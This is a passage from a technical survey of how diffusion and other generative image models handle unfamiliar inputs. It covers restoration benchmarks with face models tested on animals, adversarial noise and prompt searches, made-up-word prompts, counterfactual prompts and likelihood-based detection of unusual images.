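where x is the unknown picture, η is noise, and A describes the damage, such as blurring or deleting pixels. The method looks for a picture that both fits y and is probable according to the generator.

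For Gaussian data, measurement noise has the same effect as diffusion noise. If a component has variance λ in the training data and is measured with noise of standard deviation τ, the best estimate keeps λ/(λ + τ²) of its deviation from the mean. With λ = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, that is 80 per cent. An exact measurement preserves the component however improbable it is. If the measurement y doesn't record the component, the estimate must come from the other components and their correlations in the training pictures.

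DiffPIR, a restoration method built on a diffusion model, makes this compromise at every step. It computes the denoised estimate p, then finds the picture x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + ρ‖x − p‖²

and adds noise again before the next step. When the damage consists of missing pixels, each recorded pixel becomes (y + ρp)/(1 + ρ), and each missing pixel simply becomes p. The weight is ρ = cτ²/σ², where c is a constant chosen by the user. With c = 1 and τ = 0.05, ρ is 0.0025 when σ = 1, so the recorded pixels almost entirely follow the measurement. When σ has fallen to 0.05, ρ is 1 and the denoiser counts equally. The measurements therefore fix the recorded parts of the layout early, while the denoiser has more influence over fine detail at the end.

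*A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* classifies restoration problems by how much the plausible pictures that fit the measurements differ. Blurring keeps the overall content, and scattered missing pixels leave enough information around each gap, so the plausible pictures are usually similar. If a large block is missing, they can differ completely. Reducing the measurement noise narrows the range of plausible pictures for blurring and scattered missing pixels, but it can't reveal what was in a missing block.

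### Face models tested on animals

The benchmark tested generators trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. The test images were other pictures from CelebA-HQ, faces from the more varied FFHQ collection, and animals from AFHQ. The measurement noise was 0.05 in every test.

The five generative methods use their models differently. DiffPIR works as described above. DPS adds a correction towards the measurements at each step of the random sampler, and RED-diff adjusts a picture directly, using the denoiser's errors as a penalty. DMPlug searches for starting noise that the sampler turns into a picture matching the measurements. PnP-Flow uses a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model.

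The benchmark compared them with learned regularizers, which are simpler networks that score how natural a picture looks. The restoration method minimises that score plus the mismatch with the measurements. One regularizer, WCRR, has about 10,000 parameters. Another, LSR, has about 4 million, and its score is ‖x − D(x)‖², the squared size of the change that a denoiser D makes to the picture x. Both were trained on the same faces as the generators. PnP-LSR is a version of LSR trained on general natural images.

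The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a fall of 3 means that the squared error has doubled.

| Method | Deblurring: CelebA-HQ | FFHQ | AFHQ | Fourfold enlargement: CelebA-HQ | FFHQ | AFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPIR | 30.57 | 28.18 | 26.04 | 26.86 | 24.21 | 22.86 |
| DPS | 30.28 | 27.94 | 25.74 | 25.84 | 23.49 | 21.97 |
| RED-diff | 30.58 | 28.02 | 26.54 | 26.69 | 24.28 | 23.46 |
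| DMPlug | 28.19 | 24.53 | 22.98 | 26.14 | 23.31 | 22.07 |
| PnP-Flow | 32.00 | 29.70 | 27.72 | 27.01 | 25.28 | 23.92 |
| WCRR | 30.60 | 28.89 | 27.46 | 25.29 | 24.08 | 23.48 |
| LSR | 31.20 | 29.44 | 27.74 | 25.73 | 24.46 | 23.80 |
| PnP-LSR | 31.43 | 29.88 | 27.80 | 25.99 | 24.63 | 23.92 |

Every method did worse on animals, but much of the drop can't be due to training on faces. PnP-LSR was trained on general images, and its deblurring score still fell by 3.6 decibels. Animal photographs are probably harder to restore because fur contains a lot of fine detail. The generative methods lost 4.0 to 5.2 decibels in deblurring, which is a fairly small extra loss of 0.4 to 1.6 decibels.

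The extra loss was larger for fourfold enlargement, where the measurements contain less information. The generative methods lost 3.1 to 4.1 decibels on animals, while the learned regularizers lost 1.8 to 2.1. DiffPIR beat LSR by 1.1 decibels on celebrity faces but trailed it by 0.9 on animals. The generator filled in missing detail using what it had learned about faces, which worked for faces but was a disadvantage on animals.

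DMPlug had the largest losses. On animal images with scattered missing pixels, its score fell by 6.6 decibels, and its mismatch with the measurements was 1.8 times what noise alone would cause. This may be because DMPlug can return only images that its sampler generates. But it was also among the weakest methods on familiar faces, so its search may also have contributed.

The generative methods often produced sharper pictures even when they were less accurate. On celebrity faces, DiffPIR's results had an LPIPS distance of 0.11 from the true pictures and LSR's had 0.42, where lower means more alike. On enlarged pictures of animals, the distances were 0.46 and 0.63, so DiffPIR's advantage shrank by almost half.

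The benchmark suggests that size explains the difference, because the diffusion models have about 80 million parameters and can learn their training collection in much more detail. But the methods also differ in architecture, training and how they use the measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The benchmark also cites contrary work by Jia and colleagues (2026), who say that diffusion models generalise strongly in restoration.

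### Invented faces and ellipses

Large missing regions produce the most obvious false structure. DiffPIR filled the gap in the benchmark's cat photograph with the human face mentioned earlier, whereas WCRR and LSR filled it with a smooth patch. Both results are wrong, but the smooth patch is obviously a failure. The same tendency is useful on human faces, where DiffPIR and DPS filled the gaps with coherent features and the simpler methods again left smooth patches.

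Comparing a restored picture with its measurements doesn't reveal this kind of error. On the animals enlarged fourfold, DiffPIR's pictures were less accurate than LSR's, but they differed from the measurements by only 4 per cent more than the noise would cause. The comparison can't detect invented content in a region that the measurements don't cover.

*A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* also varied how much weight the model had in reconstructing X-ray scans of walnuts, using models trained on synthetic pictures of ellipses. When the weight was low, most methods approached the picture that best fitted the measurements, including their noise. When it was high, the generative methods turned the walnut into ellipses, although DiffPIR kept some of the walnut's structure.

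The subject of the training images doesn't reliably predict how much a mismatch will hurt the reconstruction. When DiffPIR reconstructed walnuts from X-rays taken at 32 angles, it reached 30.90 decibels with a model trained on walnuts, 27.57 with one trained on celebrity faces, 24.70 with ellipses and only 21.44 with scans of human organs, even though the organ scans came from the same kind of instrument as the walnut scans. Faces may have worked better because they contain a wider range of edges and textures, but the benchmark didn't test this.

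A strong pull can also compensate for errors in the measurements. When the X-ray angles were wrong by up to 0.7 degrees, PnP-Flow trained on walnuts lost 2.3 decibels and LSR lost 3.2. Relying more on the model made sense in that test because the pictures were familiar and the description of the scanner was wrong.

### Estimating the mismatch from damaged pictures

People restoring damaged pictures usually have no clean ones to check whether a generator suits the damaged ones. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure the mismatch between the generator and the pictures from the damaged pictures alone. It compares a denoiser trained on the right kind of picture with one trained on something else.

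With clean pictures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two training distributions p and q is

∫ E ‖∇ log p(x; σ) − ∇ log q(x; σ)‖² σ dσ

where E averages over noisy pictures of the right kind. By Tweedie's formula, the difference between the scores is the difference between the denoised estimates divided by σ². The expression therefore equals the integral of E‖D_p(x; σ) − D_q(x; σ)‖²/σ³. It adds up how much the two denoisers disagree about the same pictures at all noise levels, and gives a disagreement of a given size more weight when the noise is low.

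For damaged pictures, Shoushtari and colleagues compute the scores on the remaining parts and reweight the result to account for the missing parts. The damage must vary between pictures so that every part of the image is visible in some of them.

The method was tested on photographs of faces from FFHQ, reduced to 64 pixels square and with random 4-by-4 patches erased. The mismatched models were trained on images of animals, faces in artworks (the MetFaces collection) and microscope images. The divergence estimates stayed close to those from clean pictures when 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the patches were missing, though they lost some accuracy under heavy damage. As expected, the model trained on faces in artworks had the smallest divergence in every case.

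This test reverses the cat example, because the pictures were human faces and the unsuitable models were trained on other subjects. The divergence isn't symmetric, so the figures don't show how poorly a face model fits animal pictures. The method also assumes that both networks estimate scores accurately on pictures with holes, which neither was trained on. The ranking of the models is therefore better supported than the exact values.

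### Steering a frozen model towards one picture

A user can also try to overcome the pull by optimising the prompt. Saglietti and colleagues trained eight vectors, with 8,192 numbers in total, to make a frozen Stable Diffusion 2.1 reproduce a single picture. The vectors enter the denoiser through cross-attention, like an encoded prompt, and the training loss is the model's usual denoising error on that picture.

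The generated pictures matched the target's subject well before they matched its details. For a face, they might show a similar person in different poses and clothes after about a hundred updates. Thousands of updates later, almost every starting noise led to the same picture. Saglietti and colleagues measured the distance from the average generated picture to the target in two ways, using image-recognition features for content and the model's latent code for appearance. For targets that Stable Diffusion had itself generated, the appearance distance took a median of 21.4 times as many updates as the content distance to complete half of its total drop.

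Saglietti and colleagues repeated the test on 80 real photographs of faces, animals, vehicles and plants. The order was the same, but the ratio fell to 10.6. They suggest that the model expresses a photograph's content less readily than the content of its own pictures, so the vectors have to supply more of it. The exact ratios are uncertain because the code distance was often still falling when training stopped, which makes its halfway point look too early. This may have affected the photographs more than the generated pictures. The photographs are unfamiliar only in the sense that the model didn't generate them, since photographs of such subjects are common in its training data.

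Stranger targets gave more varied results:

- For abstract patterns and photographs with shuffled patches, the model first reproduced the colours and rough layout and only later the exact arrangement.
- For inkblots, it quickly produced inkblots in general, but not the particular one until late in training.
- For photographs in which pure red replaced every other square, it failed to reproduce the target within the 5,000 updates. The generated pictures tended to restore the underlying photograph and lose the red squares.
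- It did reproduce QR codes and cellular automata (grids generated by a simple rule), but the recognition features couldn't tell one example from another, so the order of learning is unclear.

The red squares are the clearest sign of a pull towards familiar pictures, because the optimiser was set to reproduce those squares. But there were only four targets of each kind, and a longer run or more vectors might have succeeded.

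Saglietti and colleagues offer a simple explanation based on features that are either present or absent. If a feature appears in a share p of the model's pictures, a small change to the conditioning shifts that share at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the pictures and about 0.001 for one present in a thousandth. Common features such as "a face" are therefore easy to add, while a particular pose in a particular place is hard to add. They don't claim that cross-attention follows this rule exactly.

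The learned vectors could also override a supplied picture. When Saglietti and colleagues repeated the partial regeneration of edited faces with the vectors attached, the output's distance from the supplied picture rose from 0.31 after 50 updates to 0.46 after 5,000, while its distance from the picture used to train the vectors fell to 0.18. The amount of added noise was the same each time, so noise alone doesn't determine how much of an input survives, and the prompt or its substitute determines what replaces the lost content.

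### Random and consistent errors in the score

A sampler may run the network a thousand times, so even small errors could add up. Arsenyan, Vardanyan and Dalalyan (2025) tested this in *Assessing the quality of denoising diffusion models in Wasserstein distance* by adding fresh random noise to the network's score at every step. They used pretrained models of CIFAR-10 pictures, celebrity faces and churches, and four types of noise, including one with frequent extreme values. In their published examples of CIFAR-10 pictures and faces, the images look as good as those made without the extra noise.

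The reason lies in how errors accumulate. In their notation, one step of size h is

Z′ = (1 + h)Z + 2h·s̃ + √(2h)·ξ

where Z is the current picture, s̃ is the estimated score and ξ is the fresh noise that the random sampler always adds. An error in the score enters the picture multiplied by 2h. Ignoring for the moment how later steps change it, a consistent error b contributes 2hb at each of K steps, for a total of 2Khb. Random errors of standard deviation v partly cancel, so their total is typically only 2√K·hv. For K = 1000 and h = 0.005, the totals are 10b and about 0.32v.

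The injected noise is also small compared with the sampler's own noise. Its variance per step is 4h²v², against 2h for the sampler's noise, a ratio of 2hv². With h = 0.005 and v = 1, it increases the total variance added per step by only 1 per cent. Later steps remove most of it along with the rest of the noise.

Arsenyan and colleagues proved a corresponding limit on the distance between the generated and true distributions. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one distribution's samples would have to move to match the other's. The part of the limit due to errors in the score is proportional to

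2b + √h · v

where b and v now measure the largest consistent and random errors per pixel value, and h is the largest step. Taking four times as many steps roughly halves the contribution of random errors but leaves that of consistent errors unchanged.

The proof requires the errors to stay within these limits for every possible input, and it assumes distributions with a simpler shape than collections of photographs are likely to have. It therefore supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee the result for real models. It also gives little reason to expect a face model to handle an image of a cat well, because a network that mistakes part of a cat for part of a face is likely to make similar mistakes at many successive steps. Those errors point in a consistent direction, so extra steps won't average them out.

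### Editors that discard the supplied picture

Newer image editors can also replace a picture instead of editing it. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had people rate 14 image generators on a benchmark of 3,600 tasks, half of them edits. Eight of the models, including GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and FLUX.1 Kontext, could edit a picture from a written instruction.

The editing models typically failed by either generating an entirely new picture or returning the original unchanged. Each model usually made one of these mistakes far more often than the other. Models also performed worse at editing than at generating a picture from scratch, especially when the instruction concerned only a small part of the picture.

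An editor that generates a new picture instead of changing the supplied one resembles a sampler that starts from a lot of noise and is pulled strongly towards its training data, but the cause may be different. FLUX.1 Kontext, for instance, receives the supplied picture without added noise, so the noise level doesn't limit what it can copy. The attacks on attention described earlier made such editors either ignore the supplied picture or copy it, which suggests that the same two failures here could arise from how a model divides its attention. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues attribute them more generally to a lack of fine control over small regions.

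The benchmark does contain some evidence that familiarity matters. The models did well on artworks and photographs but had trouble with screenshots, information graphics and other pictures full of text. Qwen-Image, whose developers had created synthetic training pictures containing text, did better than the others at generating text-heavy graphics. But the benchmark tested Qwen-Image only on generation from a prompt, so its result doesn't show that editors discard unfamiliar pictures more often than familiar ones. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the failures may be less common in newer editors.

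## Unusual prompts and starting points

Even without an input picture, a text-to-image generator has two inputs, the prompt and the starting noise. The noise that an editor or purifier adds to a photograph often hides small changes made to it. Changes to the prompt or the starting noise aren't hidden this way, because no noise is added to the prompt, and anyone who chooses the starting noise controls it directly.

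### How a prompt steers every step

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is built by byte pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. A common word becomes a single token, while a rare or invented one splits into several. The encoder then looks up a vector for each token and adjusts it according to the tokens before it.

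At every denoising step, the cross-attention layers compare each location in the noisy picture with each token. They turn the results into weights that add up to one and give the location a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, write the denoiser as a function of the noisy code, the step number and the encoded prompt. Of these, only the encoded prompt stays the same from step to step.

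Most systems also strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. The denoiser runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler uses

D = D_empty + w · (D_prompt − D_empty)

With w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the sampler multiplies the difference that the prompt makes by seven and a half.

The vectors don't have to come from actual text, and one that lies between two words can still produce a coherent picture. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024), Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues mixed the encoded prompts for two random nouns in varying proportions. They used 1,000 pairs of nouns and generated ten pictures for each. With an equal mix, 62 per cent of the pairs gave at least two pictures in which CLIP detected both concepts, such as a calf in a cave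 or a spider with the texture of armour. When one noun made up 90 per cent of the mix, the share was 14 to 26 per cent.

### Made-up words

Byte pair encoding lets the encoder break any invented word into pieces from its vocabulary, and these pieces often have visual associations. In 2022 Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis reported that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew birds for the phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and they suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, proposed the simpler explanation that the phrase shares opening tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

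Millière then tested more made-up words. Some were hybrids that joined pieces of real words. For example, "uccoisegeljaros", which combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced pictures of birds. Others only looked like a certain type of word. Pseudo-Latin species names produced pictures of organisms, and "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village. Hybrids whose pieces didn't match the token boundaries worked just as well, so shared tokens probably aren't the whole explanation.

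The associations didn't always carry over to other models. One hybrid of words for "butterfly" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which isn't a diffusion model and splits words differently. Another, "voiscellpajaraux", produced birds in DALL-E 2 and houses in DALL-E mini. Millière suggests that the smaller model may have responded to how French the whole word looks. The evidence is a few sample pictures per word, without success rates.

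Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, measured the effect of spelling more systematically. People tend to match the word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. The researchers built 648 nonsense words, half from letters with sharp associations, such as k, t and i, and half from letters with round ones, such as b, m and o. Stable Diffusion drew an object for each word, and CLIP scored the pictures from round to sharp. A random "sharp" word scored as sharper than a random "round" one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

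CLIP both encoded the words and scored the pictures, which could inflate this result. Human participants matched pictures to the right word 73 per cent of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but only 55 per cent for random pairs of nonsense words. The letters therefore do affect shape, but only slightly.

*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examined seven made-up words that had perfect scores in its tests and found that four of them retrieved real concepts. For example, "skogum" is close to a Swedish word for forest. The other three, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", had no known source, and the paper concludes that the model built images for them from the associations of the words' parts.

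Unknown words can also produce generic pictures. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave Midjourney 6.1 130 short prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including fantasy names, misspelled words, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten pictures recurred across unrelated prompts, including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. In longer prompts, the words the model recognised determined the picture.

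The default pictures resembled one another partly because every prompt used the same starting noise. When the researchers varied the noise, a single prompt gave different default pictures that shared only some motifs. They also analysed 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from short prompts between 2022 and 2025. About 5 per cent belonged to clusters of very similar pictures from unrelated prompts, but none of the ten earlier defaults appeared, probably because users' starting noise is usually random. Some clusters came from vague phrases made of ordinary words, so the 5 per cent doesn't measure how often Midjourney fails to recognise a word. The researchers left out Midjourney 7. Some commercial systems now rewrite prompts before using them, which may hide such defaults.

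A familiar word can also change a picture drastically. Du, Li and colleagues replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a long description of a mountain, and the mountain disappeared from the picture. They found that a peafowl takes shape in fewer denoising steps, and they argue that it therefore determines the layout first. They also ran about the first 8 of 50 steps with the prompt "a photo of a silver salmon", then changed the prompt to "a photo of a feather", and got a feather with the outline of a salmon. When they switched to a prompt for a magician instead, the image had no recognisable magician, so the early steps had fixed an outline that the new prompt couldn't easily change.

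### Searching a GAN's latent codes

Because a GAN works in a single pass, it is fairly easy to search for a latent code (the list of random numbers it starts from) that gives a chosen picture. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, started from a random code z and used gradient descent to reduce

L(z) = d(x, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where x is the target picture, G(z) is the GAN's output and d is the mean squared difference between them. The penalty ρ(z) keeps the mean, variance and higher moments of the numbers in z close to those of an ordinary random code.

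The 128 targets were handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes and photographs of objects, all from outside the GANs' training data. The table gives the average squared error for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training pictures | Code of 100 numbers | 256 numbers | 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0106 | 0.0051 | 0.0037 |
| House numbers | 0.0186 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 |
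| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.0631 | 0.0529 | 0.0437 |

An error of 0.0037 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.06 per pixel value, and the CIFAR-10 GAN's pictures were clearly recognisable as their targets. The GAN trained on digits failed to reproduce the targets even with the longest code. Pasquini and colleagues found lower errors in GANs trained on more varied pictures, though they compared only three collections. Another type of GAN, built from residual networks, resisted the search even after training on CIFAR-10, so the architecture matters too.

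Longer codes help because they allow the picture to vary in more independent ways. Small changes to a code of 100 numbers can alter the picture in at most 100 such ways, while a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values. Pasquini and colleagues also say that the results depend strongly on the size of the pictures. But they measured errors only on pictures of this size, so their figures support the claim about code length but not the one about picture size. Larger pictures would presumably be harder to match with a code of the same length.

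Nearly all the codes passed statistical tests for randomness, but these tests check only which values occur in a code, not their order. A code sorted from smallest to largest would also pass, although a random draw is almost never sorted. Passing the tests therefore doesn't mean that the GAN is likely to produce a shoe or a handwritten letter by chance.

A diffusion model's starting noise has as many values as the picture or code it generates, so it doesn't have this bottleneck. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) reports that a model trained only on dog faces could reconstruct human faces, churches and astrophysical images. The noise for each reconstruction came from running the deterministic sampler in reverse. In the Gaussian model, a picture that lies ten standard deviations from the training mean along some direction needs starting noise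 about ten standard deviations from zero. Real models behave similarly. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) reports that when a diffusion autoencoder trained on faces encoded a horse, the noise contained traces of the picture and no longer looked normally distributed.

### Starting noise that defeats the prompt

Even ordinary starting noise influences an image's colours and poses, whatever the prompt, according to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some noise arrays produce pictures that fit the prompt even under weak guidance, while others produce pictures that depart from it despite strong guidance.

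In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) searched for noise that makes the generator fail. They started with random noise and changed each value by up to 1, the standard deviation of the noise, until image classifiers no longer detected the object named in a prompt such as "A photo of a cat". The gradient fades over hundreds of denoising steps, so during the search they also mixed a little of the change into an intermediate step and calculated the gradient from there. They removed this shortcut before generating the final picture.

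Three people checked the pictures because classifiers can fail to recognise a correct image of a cat. They confirmed a failure in 80.7 per cent of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 74.6 per cent on DeepFloyd. By the researchers' tests, 12.7 per cent of the successful arrays for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were outliers. With standard projected gradient ascent, 12.5 per cent of searches succeeded and 75 per cent of the arrays were outliers. As with the GAN codes, passing such tests doesn't show how often a random draw would give a similar array.

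In one of the two kinds of failure, some starting arrays gave distorted pictures regardless of the prompt. These arrays formed connected regions, and every sample from a given region led to a similar distortion. Random sampling also produced such pictures, so they can occur without a deliberate search.

Other arrays produced natural-looking pictures without the requested object. The prompt still had some influence on these pictures, since the examples show backgrounds associated with the object, although the researchers call them unrelated to the prompt. In five categories that the researchers chose because they were especially fragile, random noise produced such pictures 2.7 per cent of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2 per cent with version 1.5 and 50.5 per cent with GLIDE, an earlier model. The rates for typical prompts are probably lower.

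The same researchers searched for prompts that fail when the starting noise is random. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but replacing "and" with "fighting" removed the cat from 97 per cent of the pictures. They also optimised a single token vector that corresponds to no real word. Adding it to "A photo of a cat" made the model draw a car instead.

### New combinations of familiar attributes

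Image generators sometimes handle unusual prompts correctly. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained a diffusion model on 200,000 small pictures of circles. Each circle was red or blue and large or small, on a light or dark background, which makes eight combinations. The training pictures covered only a base combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The researchers then asked for the other four, which differ from the base in two or three attributes, and the model drew all of them correctly.

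Four training combinations can be enough if each attribute has a fixed effect on the picture, whatever the other attributes are. There are then only four unknowns, the base picture and the three effects, and the four combinations determine them. If the attributes interact, there are four more unknowns, one for each pair of attributes and one for all three together. The training pictures contain no information about these. The simplest rule sets them to zero, which in this case gives the right answer for the unseen combinations.

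Ge and colleagues argue that models extrapolate well when the correct rule is the simplest one that fits the training data. To test this, they replaced the diffusion model with a small two-layer network and trained it to copy three numbers. The training examples lay near four corners of a cube, but the network also copied correctly near the other four. They then trained other networks to copy correctly near the first four corners and give wrong answers near the rest. These networks had a larger sum of squared weights.

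The correct rule was therefore simpler for the small network, but the researchers didn't measure simplicity in the diffusion model. Their mathematical results also assume that the correct rule is the simplest one that fits. If every wrong rule is more complex by at least a fixed margin, their method's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

### Counterfactual prompts

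A prompt can also contradict how the world works. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, with three prompts for each scenario. The factual prompt follows the real world. The explicit prompt changes a law and describes the visible result. The implicit prompt gives only the changed law, so the model has to work out the result. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for some of the models, as judged by the vision-language model Qwen3-VL.

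| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

All 14 models scored lower on counterfactual prompts, and a second judge, Gemini-3-Pro, gave the same overall pattern. The scoring rule exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a model gets zero for both counterfactual prompts in a scenario if its factual picture scores below 0.5. BAGEL-CoT, which adds an explicit reasoning stage to BAGEL, did better than the ordinary version at every level, so some failures probably come from not working out what to draw.

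Lei and colleagues suggest that strong associations from training can make counterfactual prompts harder, since Qwen-Image kept less of its factual score than some weaker models did. But the five models that scored highest on factual prompts also scored highest on explicit counterfactual prompts.

Further tests on ten of the models examined unfamiliar combinations and unfamiliar rules separately. The models scored 0.80 to 0.90 on pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on common pairs. They can therefore usually combine familiar things in new ways, as the circle model did. They did much worse on rules in a test with simple symbols, scoring 0.19 to 0.61 on real rules and 0.07 to 0.53 on altered ones, such as gravity pulling to the left. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 on real rules and 0.52 on altered ones, so its main problem in this test was applying rules of either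 kind.

Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of key objects and attributes in the explicit prompts with descriptions, to weaken the names' associations. Scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.09, so the names account for a small part of the difficulty.

### Why these inputs have strong effects

A prompt acts on the denoised estimate at every step, while a change to a supplied picture enters only once. At each step, the deterministic sampler closes part of the gap between the current image x and the denoised estimate D, in proportion to the fall in noise. Suppose that a prompt shifts D by the same amount b at every step, and ignore how the denoiser reacts to the resulting changes in x. By the end, the picture has shifted by

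b · (1 − σ_end/σ_start)

which is almost exactly b when the noise falls from 80 to 0.002. Under the same assumption, a single change to x at the start shrinks by the factor σ_end/σ_start and practically disappears. It can survive only if the denoiser's later estimates respond to it.

Training also makes the denoiser depend on the prompt. At high noise, many clean pictures are plausible, and the caption is the best available clue to which one is right. The early, high-noise steps of generation settle the layout, as in the salmon-shaped feather example.

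The starting noise strongly affects the picture mainly because changes to it can be so large. In the Gaussian model, a full run from σ = 80 keeps 2.5 per cent of a change along a direction with variance 4. Changing the starting noise by one standard deviation, or 80, therefore changes the picture by 2, which is one standard deviation of the training pictures along that direction. An 8/255 pixel change is only 0.06 on the −1 to 1 scale, so even if an editor started from less noise and preserved the whole change, the effect would be about 3 per cent as large. A small pixel change may have a larger effect in a latent model, because the image encoder can amplify it before noise covers it.

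These comparisons don't put every input on the same scale. Replacing "peak" with "peafowl" changes only a few letters, but it can move the encoded prompt a long way, and that distance has no natural equivalent as a limit on pixel changes.

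## Why simple unfamiliar images can receive high likelihood

Image models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images that are simpler than their training pictures. Training raises a model's likelihood on its training pictures, and the total probability is always one, so unfamiliar pictures would seem to end up with low likelihoods. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using low likelihood under a density model to flag inputs unlike the training data, but this method fails badly on the simpler images.

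In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore assigns a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

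A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. The digits scored 1.833 bits per dimension and the clothing 2.958, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Two other types of generator had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't help. The effect runs in one direction only, and a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

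Yet samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, so an explanation has to cover both why these simple pictures have high density and why the model never generates them.

### High density in a small volume

Even in a Gaussian distribution, an input unlike typical samples can have a higher density than they do. For an array x of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest when every value is zero. For a random sample, ‖x‖² averages 3,072, which puts its log-density about 1,536 below that of the all-zero array.

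But samples almost never come near zero. Their length ‖x‖ is close to √3072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and fewer than one sample in a trillion is shorter than 50. This is because a thin shell of radius r has a volume proportional to r³⁰⁷¹. Doubling the radius from 27.7 to 55.4 multiplies the shell's volume by about 10⁹²⁴, while the density falls by a factor of only about 10⁵⁰⁰. If zero stands for mid-grey, a plain grey square has the highest density of any picture, but in practice the model will never generate one.

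The typical set is the shell that contains nearly all the samples. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that simple unfamiliar pictures lie in high-density regions outside the typical set. Their evidence includes a model trained on Fashion-MNIST that gave an all-black picture the highest density of any input they tested, although nobody had seen the model generate one.

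However, a single Gaussian can't account for the size of the effect. Whatever its variances, its highest log-density exceeds its average by only 0.72 bits per dimension. The advantage was 1.08 bits per dimension for house numbers and 2.88 for flat colours.

The typical-set explanation suggests flagging pictures whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. For a batch of M pictures, the test of Nalisnick and colleagues calculates

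| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training pictures. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold, which they set by resampling familiar pictures that they had kept out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

The test fails when different kinds of pictures have similar likelihoods. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same likelihoods, so the test couldn't separate them even in large batches. Another generator, trained on clothing, gave pictures of letters the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1 per cent of batches of 25 letter pictures.

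### Contrast and complexity

The typical set explains why a model might never generate a high-density picture, but not why house numbers have a high density. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) attributed the high density to low variance. The two collections have roughly the same mean, but pixel values vary less in SVHN, so house numbers lie closer to the centre of the distribution. As this predicts, reducing the contrast of either collection raised its likelihood.

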